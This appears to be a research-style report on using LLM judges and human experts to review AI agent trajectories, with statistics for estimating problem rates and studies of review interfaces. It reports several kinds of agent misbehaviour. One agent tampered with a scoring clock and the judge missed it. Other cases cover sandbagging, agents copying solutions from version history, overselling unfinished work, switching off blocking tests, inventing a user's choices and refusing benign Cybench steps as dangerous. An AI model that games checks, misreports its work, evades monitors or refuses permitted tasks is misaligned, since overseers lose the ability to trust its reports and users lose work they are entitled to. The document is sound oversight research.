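METR warns that these results may overstate how well the judges perform. It had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and found no natural sandbagging when it searched its past runs. Most of the problem runs came from instructing a model to underperform and then having another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning text. The behaviour in these runs is often obvious, and an agent with a real motive might be more careful.

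The share of bad runs in the reviewed set, 62%, depends partly on which runs METR chose to include, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat. If 10 runs in 1,000 involved reward hacking, the best judge would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 50. Reading those 59 or so runs may be reasonable for a team that would otherwise have to read all 1,000, but a flag wouldn't prove that a run involved reward hacking.

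Moving the threshold may not help much either. Many of METR's judges gave almost every transcript a 0 or a 10, so most thresholds would divide the transcripts in nearly the same way.

### Why judges miss problems

An automated judge may miss errors because it doesn't know enough about the work it is judging. When Jia and colleagues gave their judges only general definitions of good planning and sound logic, the logic judge caught 58% of logic errors and the planning judge caught 33% of planning errors. When they added a description of the agent system and one or two labelled examples, the logic judge caught 84% and the planning judge 52%. Most of the gain probably came from the examples, since the description alone barely helped the single judge identify errors.

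Somebody can write down that knowledge about a particular agent, but professional judgement is harder to put into a prompt. In the research study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the right objections but didn't separate the fatal ones from the minor ones. A claims judge could similarly note that an invoice has no date, the customer's name is misspelled and the floor joists are rotten, without recognising that only the rot suggests an old leak.

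Judges fail to report other faults because nobody asked about them. Suppose the insurer asks the judge whether the payment was right, whether the agent checked the exclusions and whether the message was clear. An agent that also opened the customer's medical file could pass all three checks.

Asking the judge to report anything else that looks wrong can produce a lot of false flags. AgentRewardBench asked its judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. When the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, only about 7% of these flags were right. The rate may have been low because side effects were rare, and newer judges should do better, but somebody would still have to read the flags.

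A judge can also accept the agent's account of what it did, such as a statement that no exclusion applies. Ma and colleagues tell their judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's claims, which is a sensible instruction for any judge. It works only if the judge gets the tool results, because a judge that sees only the agent's summary has nothing to check the claims against.

In one MALT run, METR asked an agent to make a program faster. The agent instead changed the clock that the scoring program used, so that the elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. A comment in its code called this a "tiny 'performance trick'". The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with timers. The "performance trick" label may have lowered the score, but the same comment openly described shrinking the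 time that the scoring program would measure. METR's only explanation is that the judge overlooked it.

Long runs make such oversights more likely. Many *TRAIL* trajectories exceeded the models' input limits, and Jia and colleagues had to remove repeated messages before their judges could read them. More material can also make a judge worse at a particular question. In *AgentRewardBench*, when GPT-4o mini read only the agent's reasoning and actions, it detected 59% of the runs in which the agent kept repeating its actions. It detected only 17% when Lù and colleagues added the final page as both text and a screenshot. The extra material made its verdicts on success slightly more precise, so the best input depends on the question.

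### What judges do well

An automated judge can read every step of every run. In ClawTrack, grading a trajectory took about 51,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 238,000 for the agent's own work. At that ratio, it would be practical for an insurer to have a judge grade the agent's runs on all 1,000 of its monthly claims.

An automated judge applies the same written standard to the first run and the last, though not perfectly. Wu and colleagues had four different models grade identical trajectories with the same rubrics, and the average correlation between any two models' scores was 0.81. This suggests that the rubric influenced the scores more than the choice of model did.

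Automated judges sometimes find errors that people miss. During their manual checks, Jia and colleagues noticed that the judges had flagged real errors that *TRAIL*'s annotators had not marked. They don't say how many, but the finding means that human labels are not a complete list of errors. On 17 runs of a commercial data agent, two of the judges also found recurring faults that the team traced to the agent's design, and its developers adopted several of the resulting changes.

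Judges sometimes reject a correct answer because the agent did not find evidence for it. In the comparison by Elkoussy and Perez, the rule classed about half of the two larger models' answers as correct but unsupported, apparently because the models remembered the projects from their training. The judge accepted only 6% of all answers as supported by the evidence, so it usually rejected correct answers that the agent had not looked up, which an ordinary outcome test would have passed.

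### What stronger models will and won't fix

Stronger models should miss fewer faults that are plainly visible in the trajectory, such as the altered clock, and handle long runs better. They will probably also have more general knowledge of insurance, medicine and law. METR expects better prompts, further training and more capable models to substantially reduce its judges' failures.

A stronger model still can't apply this insurer's requirement for an exclusion check unless the prompt includes it, and it can't determine whether the insurer should value speed over a second photograph. Some problems also leave no evidence in the trajectory. METR points out that sandbagging can look just like the work of a weaker model, so detecting it may require comparing results across many tasks. A claims judge that reads only one run has the same difficulty detecting a well-forged invoice.

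It is harder to predict whether judges will get better at catching agents' false justifications. A better judge will compare more of the agent's claims with the tool results, but a better agent may write more convincing explanations or leave fewer signs of what it did.

Better agents will also make problems rarer, which lowers a judge's precision. If 0.5% of runs are bad, a judge must wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of good runs for at least half of its flags to be right. The Claude judge in MM-ToolSandBox wrongly failed 27% of good runs.

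## Choosing what experts read, and combining their labels with judge scores

An organisation with an imperfect judge still has to decide which runs its experts should read. Suppose the insurer's agent has settled 10,000 claims and 200 of the runs (2%) are problematic. The judge flags 80% of the problematic runs and 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problematic** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
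| **Good** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

At 15 minutes a run, reading every run would take 2,500 hours. Reading only the 650 flagged runs takes about 163 hours, and a quarter of them contain real problems, so the claims handlers find roughly one problem an hour. That is a good use of their time, but they learn nothing about the other 40 problems, which are in runs that weren't flagged.

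### The 40 runs nobody flagged

If the handlers read only flagged runs, they learn that 160 flags were right and 490 were wrong. They would see the same numbers whether the judge had missed no bad runs (100% recall) or 400 (29% recall). An insurer that used only these runs to improve the judge would probably make it flag fewer runs, and wouldn't notice if it also began to miss more bad ones.

The handlers therefore have to read some unflagged runs, chosen at random. Only 40 of the 9,350 are bad, or about one in 234. The chance that *n* random runs are all good is (1 − 40/9,350)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 700. So they must read about 700 unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run. This takes another 175 hours, and they would find three on average.

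A count of three is also too small for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Scaled up to all the unflagged runs, that means between 8 and 117 missed problems, which puts recall between 58% and 95%.

If the handlers find no problems in *n* random reads, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, again at 95% confidence. This is called the **rule of three**. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 1.2% limit for 250 prescription renewals in Utah came from the same calculation.

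If experts read 300 unflagged runs and find no problems, the problem rate among unflagged runs is at most about 1%. Across 9,350 unflagged runs, that could still mean 94 missed problems, which would put the judge's recall as low as 63%. If 40 of the unflagged runs were bad, experts would still find no problems in 300 reads about 28% of the time.

If the judge gives scores, the handlers can improve on random reading. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends including cases near the judge's threshold when checking its labels. Suppose 1,350 of the unflagged runs had middling scores and contained 30 of the 40 misses. Reading 135 of those runs at random would give the handlers a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Because they would be reading a tenth of the group, each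 bad run they found would represent about ten in the group.

Experts would still need to read some of the other 8,000 runs, because the judge was confident but wrong on ten of them. This approach also doesn't help much with a judge like METR's, which gave almost every transcript a 0 or a 10.

The guide also suggests looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. At the claims desk, a complicated claim that the agent settled in three steps would be worth reading. These runs are good for finding new kinds of problem, but they can't be used to estimate how common problems are, because the handlers picked them for looking odd.

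### Correcting the judge's rate

The judge flagged 6.5% of the runs, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to automated judges.

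The correction needs the judge's recall and its **specificity**, the share of good runs that it passes, which is 95% here. The flags consist of the bad runs it catches and the good runs it wrongly flags:

flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the claims agent, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, or 2%.

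The correction matters even if the insurer only wants to follow a trend. Suppose it rewrites the agent's instructions and cuts the share of bad runs from 2% to 1%. The flag rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, because most flags are false and the new instructions don't reduce those. A manager who watched only the raw rate would conclude that the new instructions had barely helped.

The judge's recall and specificity are estimates from runs that both the experts and the judge have labelled, and small errors in them can change the answer a lot.

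| Recall used | Specificity used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 96% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 94% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 93% | −0.7% |

A one-point error in specificity can cut the estimate by two-thirds, and a two-point error can make it negative, while a ten-point error in recall hardly changes it. Because 98% of the runs are good, one point of specificity amounts to 98 flags per 10,000 runs, and ten points of recall amount to only 20. When problems are rare, experts therefore have to label many good runs to measure specificity precisely enough for the correction to be usable.

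Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 expert labels, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, as it should, while an interval built from the raw judge score almost never did. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

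### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two kinds of label is **prediction-powered inference**. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists with a few careful measurements and many easily obtained predictions. Experts label a random sample of runs and subtract their rate from the judge's rate on the same runs. They then subtract that difference from the judge's rate on the runs they did not read.

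Suppose the handlers read 1,000 random runs and find that 20 are bad. The judge flagged 65 of the same 1,000, so it overstated the rate by 4.5 percentage points. It also flagged 6.5% of the other 9,000 runs, and subtracting 4.5 points gives an estimated 2% of runs that are bad. The method doesn't require separate estimates of recall and specificity, and it also works for scores and averages.

In that example the handlers' labels alone already gave 2%, so the judge's scores didn't change the estimate. The scores help when the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose 26 of the 1,000 sampled runs are bad, and the judge flags 7% of the sample but 6.4% of the remaining runs. The handlers' labels alone would give an estimate of 2.6%. The judge overstated the rate in the sample by 4.4 points (7.0 − 2.6), so the corrected estimate is 6.4 − 4.4, or 2.0%. The correction lowers the estimate because the judge's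 higher flag rate in the sample showed that it contained more than its share of bad runs.

But false flags also vary by chance. Suppose the sample has exactly 20 bad runs, but the judge wrongly flags 56 good runs instead of the typical 49. It then flags 7.2% of the sample and 6.4% of the rest, and the estimate becomes 6.4 − 5.2 = 1.2%. The handlers' labels alone would have given the correct rate of 2%, so the correction made the estimate worse.

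When problems are rare and the judge raises many false flags, the second kind of accident has the larger effect. *PPI++* (2023) reduces the judge's influence when its labels are unreliable. It starts from the experts' rate and applies only a fraction of the adjustment. For the claims judge, the best fraction is about 0.22, which would give an estimate of roughly 1.8% in the last example.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and gives formulas for how much each estimate varies. The first four rows below apply those formulas to the claims agent. The last row uses the standard calculation for a sample drawn separately from two groups.

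| How the insurer spends 1,000 expert reads | Margin around 2% (95% confidence) | Bad runs the experts read |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs, with the recall and specificity formula | ±2.0 points | about 20 |
| Random runs, with plain prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points | about 20 |
| Random runs, with the experts' labels alone | ±0.9 points | about 20 |
| Random runs, with *PPI++* | ±0.8 points | about 20 |
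| All 650 flagged runs and 350 random unflagged ones | ±0.7 points | about 161 |

The margins are approximate, especially in the last row, where the experts would expect to find only one or two misses. Still, the first two methods give a less precise estimate than the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* improves the estimate about as much as 200 more expert reads would, which would save the insurer 50 hours.

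The last row has the smallest margin and gives the handlers eight times as many bad runs to learn from. If the 350 unflagged runs all turn out clean, the handlers know of 160 bad runs, and by the rule of three, there could be up to about 80 more. They can report a rate between 1.6% and 2.4%.

The same judge would contribute more if problems were common. At a base rate of 50%, the recall and specificity formula would beat the experts' labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough to improve on human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. An insurer therefore can't tell from a judge's reputation whether it will make an estimate more precise.

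### Labels from a different set of runs

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, estimates from prediction-powered inference vary less than those from the recall and specificity formula. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula anyway because it still works when the labelled runs and the live runs have different base rates.

Suppose the insurer calibrates its judge on an old test set in which half the runs are bad. The judge flags 42.5% of that set, 7.5 points below the true rate. Plain prediction-powered inference would add those 7.5 points to the live flag rate of 6.5% and report 14%. The formula would still return 2%, because it uses only the judge's recall and specificity.

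That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets of runs. If the good runs in the test set are simple claims, the judge might pass 98% of them. Using 98% instead of the true 95% would give a corrected rate of 5.8%.

The same problem arises when an organisation calibrates a judge on one agent and reuses the figures for another. Suppose the insurer tries a new agent that makes mistakes in 1% of runs instead of 2%. The new agent also writes long explanations, which cause the judge to wrongly flag 7% of its good runs instead of 5%. The judge then flags 7.7% of all runs. With the recall and specificity measured on the old agent, the formula gives a mistake rate of 3.6%, and the insurer would reject the better agent.

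*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a test of academic knowledge, with two larger models as judges. It measured each judge's quality as recall plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

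In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, its scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In the harder of the two subjects, one comparison with shared calibration confidently favoured the less accurate model.

A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies any error in the numerator and worsens the mismatch. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing figures between models. Experts then have to label runs from every model at least once, which removes much of the saving. His base models are small, and a stronger judge may behave more evenly across models, but the insurer would have to check.

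### When the experts are wrong

All these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and leave other cases to future work. The physicians in HealthBench often disagreed, so the effect of labeling mistakes is worth calculating.

Suppose the handlers label 1,000 random runs, of which 20 are bad. The judge catches 16 of these and wrongly flags 49 good runs.

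| What the experts do | Corrected rate | Recall they measure for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Label every run correctly | 2.0% | 80% |
| Miss a quarter of the bad runs, regardless of the judge's verdict | 1.5% | 80% |
| Miss the same four runs as the judge | 1.6% | 100% |
| Find every bad run but wrongly fail 1% of the good ones | 3.0% | 55% |
| Miss five bad runs and wrongly fail five good ones | 2.0% | 61% |

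Prediction-powered inference and the formula give the same corrected rate in every row because both estimate the rate the experts would have found if they had read every trajectory. Having experts read more trajectories narrows the margin of error around that rate but doesn't bring it closer to the truth.

When problems are rare, an expert who is slightly too strict distorts the estimated problem rate more than one who misses a fair number of problems. Wrongly failing one good run in a hundred can raise the estimate by half. A second expert should therefore recheck the runs that the first one failed, as well as a sample of those that passed.

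The third row is the most worrying for an organisation that wants to trust its judge. If the handlers see the judge's verdict first and tend to accept it, they may pass the runs it passed, and the judge then appears to catch every failure. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding both the judge's output and the researchers' expected result from the labellers.

In the last row, the experts' errors cancel out, so the rate is correct, but the judge looks much worse than it is. An insurer might replace a good judge because of random mistakes by its staff.

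Mistaken labels also stop the formula from protecting against a difference in base rate between the test set and the live claims. Suppose the experts miss a quarter of the bad runs in the test set where half the runs are bad. Those runs are labeled good, so the judge's correct flags on them count as false ones, and its measured specificity falls from 95% to 80%. The corrected rate for the live claims is then −22.5%. The insurer can tell that a negative rate is wrong, but the 1.5% in the table looks reasonable.

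### Writing and validating a judge

The guide by Dubois and colleagues describes how to get from raw logs to a judge with known accuracy. It has seven steps: define the purpose, prepare the logs, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. In the guide, a scanner is any automated search, whether by keyword or with a language model as a judge. The examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source library that runs scanners and compares their output with human labels.

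In the guide's main example, a model scored unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers wanted to know whether the test had worked properly. They removed empty and incomplete runs from their logs and made the records consistent. Then they read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent sometimes refused to take key steps, calling them too dangerous, or stopped halfway.

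They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. So they wrote a judge that sorted each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. They tried it on ten transcripts and then on ten more. The judge sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, so they changed the prompt.

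Next, a researcher labelled a validation set by hand, and the team compared the judge's output with those labels on 400 samples. The judge chose the right category 99.0% of the time. For whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.998. The guide names GPT-5 as the judge but reports these scores for Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

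While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible. They added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the judge on the validation set.

The second run was not an independent test, because the researchers had chosen the new wording after seeing those cases. A stricter test would set aside some of the labelled runs, say 100 of the 400, and not look at them until the wording was final.

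Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question, but part of the answer can be calculated. To measure a recall of around 80% to within ten points, the insurer needs about 60 bad runs. At a base rate of 2%, the handlers would have to read about 3,000 random runs to find that many. They can't take all 60 from the runs the judge flagged, because those exclude the bad runs it missed. To get enough bad runs, the insurer can pool labels over several months, sample more heavily where the judge was unsure, or plant known errors.

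The guide also advises revalidating the whole setup after any change of model, because different models may interpret the same rubric differently.

### A search of real coding sessions

In August 2026, researchers used a similar process to estimate how often coding agents mislead their users or evade checks in ordinary work. They examined 8,600 sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own use of coding agents. They looked for overselling, where the agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a review process without permission, for example by switching off a test that blocks its code.

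Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from a description and labelled examples, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of human labels. After several revisions, they added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenge each severe flag. Sol had to write the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong before deciding whether the flag should stand. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

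They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one session, the agent tried to ask the user questions through a broken tool, which returned 16 empty answers. The agent then invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow.

This process was good at removing false flags, which was its purpose. But a challenger that reads only severe flags can't find severe cases that the judge missed, and the researchers did not publish the judge's recall or specificity. At such low flag rates, both figures greatly affect the estimate of the true rate. If recall were 80%, a flag rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 2.3% with a specificity of 99.9%, but about 1.1% with a specificity of 99%.

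The judge also had trouble with omissions, such as an agent that declared its code ready without launching a required review. To spot a missing step, the judge had to check the whole transcript. The claims agent's skipped exclusion check is hard to spot for the same reason.

Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules that the agent could break. The 1.9% therefore depends heavily on which users were in the dataset. Because sessions by the same person are not independent, an ordinary margin of error would be too narrow. The researchers also warn against comparing models, since people used them for different tasks.

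### Hodoscope and problems nobody has described

A judge needs a description of what to look for, and reading runs at random is slow. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding problems that nobody has thought to describe. It relies on bad behaviour often being more common in some groups of runs than in others. For example, one model may have learned a trick that others haven't, or an agent may cheat only on a test with a loophole. The tool shows a reviewer what is distinctive about one group of runs, and the reviewer decides whether it is bad.

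The tool first splits each trajectory into single actions, usually tool calls. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out details such as file names, so that searching for a function looks the same in one project as in another.

Another model turns each summary into an **embedding**, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard technique reduces these lists to points on a flat map, where similar actions appear close together. Hodoscope then calculates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

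difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

Areas where the group has more than its share appear in red, and areas where it has less appear in blue. The reviewer clicks on points in a red area to read the original actions. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favours distinctive actions but spreads them across the map so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar ones.

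The insurer could compare this month's claims agent with last month's. If the new version had started to close difficult claims and open new ones for the same leak, those actions would form a red patch. A claims handler who clicked on a few would recognise the trick, even if nobody had written a rule against it.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on three sets of programming runs, with more than 63,000 actions in total. They measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

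| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

These are averages over ten repetitions, each on a random half of the actions. Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. About 1.1% of the actions there were clear cases. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. Cheaper models from 2024 summarised and embedded about as well as the newer ones.

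The exploits on ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench were already known, but the one on Commit0 was new. Commit0 removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. Its designers had left the project's version history in place, so an agent could copy the original code from there. When the researchers compared models, a cluster of actions that searched this history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5.

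After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the model took almost four times as long. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, those four models each solved about two fewer tasks, which could partly be chance, but MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer, which is harder to explain by chance.

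Someone reading in random order would have reached the Commit0 exploit after six actions on average, so anyone who read a little of MiniMax-M2.5's record had a good chance of seeing it. For a problem this common, deciding to read the runs at all matters more than the order in which they are read.

The researchers also showed a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, an action of the same kind from SWE-bench, in which an agent searched a project's history for the official solution. The judge labelled it "a routine investigation step" and flagged the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit. Its first answer is understandable because programmers often search version histories. The test covered one type of action and one judge, so it doesn't show how often judges miss new exploits.

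Once a reviewer has found a problem, a judge can look for other cases of it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the prompts of four judges. The two oldest and weakest judges improved, with GPT-4o mini's AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.68. But the strongest, GPT-5.4 mini, got worse. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of good runs, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on those particular tricks. In 200 runs with cheating, it would miss 84 instead of 28, so a team should measure recall again even after a change that looks like an improvement.

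Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and a fault that every version of the claims agent shares won't stand out. A problem that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. A red patch may be harmless, because two agents can work differently but equally well.

Skipped steps are also harder to spot on the map, because an exclusion check that never happened has no point there. If the new agent skips the check more often than the old one, the area for exclusion checks should turn blue and a handler might notice, but if both versions skip it equally often, the map will look normal.

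The measure of success was also generous, because it stopped at the first clear case and assumed that the reviewer would recognise it. The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on tests looks like. All three tests involved programming, and nobody has yet shown that a claims handler could use such a map to find a breach of insurance procedure.

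## How a review screen should show a long run

Once the insurer has chosen a run for a claims handler to read, it has to decide what to show her. A list of every step can make the one that matters hard to find, and a summary may leave it out.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of a full record a reviewer needs. Two researchers read 96 runs of agents doing tasks on websites and marked the steps a reviewer would need to verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed. Most of the others were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. At that rate, someone reviewing a 100-step run would read about 75 unnecessary steps.

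Some of those 75 steps could still matter to a reviewer who is checking the agent's conduct. For example, if the claims agent opened a customer's medical file and then didn't use it, that step would not count as evidence for the payment.

An agent's own summary leaves out much more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of their actions in SWE-chat, the public dataset of real coding sessions. The final message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether the developer later had to correct the agent, so a reader can't take a report that omits a lot as a sign that the agent needed correcting.

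Much of this omission is harmless. Readers don't need a sentence about every file an agent opened, and the last message of a long session may cover only the last request. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing. Still, a claims agent that planned to check the exclusions but skipped that step could write a summary that suggests it checked them.

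### Small errors in a long list

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better display through three studies at Microsoft, with 12 participants each. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its standard screen shows browser screenshots next to the plan, each action with the agent's reason for it, and summaries of groups of actions.

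In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or take over the browser. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list the tuna appetizers on a cookery website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that hit a time limit or a technical fault, participant and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

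Most of the mistakes were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents can get a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent happened to ask and the other because they were watching at the right moment.

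Nine of the 12 participants found the text, plans or screenshots verbose, repetitive or hard to understand. The error counts depend on the agent's ability as well as the reviewers', so they don't show how well people check a finished run, which the two later studies tested directly.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For the second study, the researchers replaced the long list with three kinds of summary. The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The **cited summary** was a short text describing the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The **specification** was a checklist of requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family didn't want to bring guests.

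Participants judged three finished tasks with each design, without knowing that two of the three answers were wrong. They could always open the full record. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about wrong outputs | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right about correct outputs | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
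| Average time on wrong outputs | 7 min 7 s | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 2 s |
| Times participants referred to the full record | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows the overall process clearly but hides what happened within each step. For the claims agent, a flowchart would show the claim, the policy, the calculation and the payment in order, which looks like a sensible way to settle a claim.

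The ranking of the designs is uncertain. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. With 23 judgements per design, the gap of 26 percentage points between flowchart and specification has a 95% margin of about 28 points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because each person made two of the judgements. Participants also spent longest on the specification and went back to the full record most often when using it, so the extra reading may have helped as much as the checklist did.

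The researchers also settled part of the answer key after the study had started. Participants could reply that they had insufficient information, and during the study the researchers realised that this was a valid answer for some tasks. Before the analysis began, one of them decided which tasks those were.

On average, participants liked the specification best and the full Magentic-UI screen least. But when eight of them ranked the designs by how well each would help them check an answer, the full screen came first. They seem to have wanted the detail without having to read all of it.

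### A combined design made reviewers faster and surer

The third study tested a screen that kept the full record and added the specification below it as a guide. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a piece of evidence for a requirement scrolled the record to the right passage and highlighted it in the screenshot. The study compared this screen with a copy of the standard one.

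Twelve new participants each judged four outputs on each screen, two of which were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks between the two screens, which removed the main weakness of the second study. They set a soft limit of five minutes per task.

Participants were right about 35 of 48 outputs (73%) on the standard screen and 37 of 48 (77%) on the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs on each screen, so the new design did not help them find more faults in this sample. The whole improvement came from correct outputs, of which participants rejected two on the standard screen and none on the new one.

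It did help them find the same number faster. Participants who caught a wrong output took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the standard one. They were also more confident, but not in a useful way. These are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the participant did | Standard screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a wrong output | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 |
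| Accepted a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

On the standard screen, people who accepted a wrong output were noticeably less confident than those who accepted a correct one, but on the new screen that difference disappeared. If the insurer sent every low-confidence decision to a second handler, the standard screen would give it some useful warnings, while the new one might give it none.

### How much the numbers can support

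Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as **Hedges' g**, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual values typically vary. Among people who accepted a wrong output, confidence rose by 1.18 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives 0.88, and a correction for the small sample reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

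| Effect of the new screen | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all outputs | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong output | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all outputs | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong output | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study gives no good reason to think the design improves accuracy, but it can't rule that out. The gain in speed might also be due to chance. Only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. That result is based on 11 judgements per screen, and the calculation treats them as independent even though one person could supply two of them.

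The way the researchers made the checklist may explain some of the misplaced confidence. They wrote all the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A working version, in which a program filled in the checklist, would make different mistakes and perhaps more of them, so it could do better or worse than this one.

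Participants could also use a browser without restriction, and many did the task themselves, which few people would do routinely. This may have made the results for the two screens more similar.

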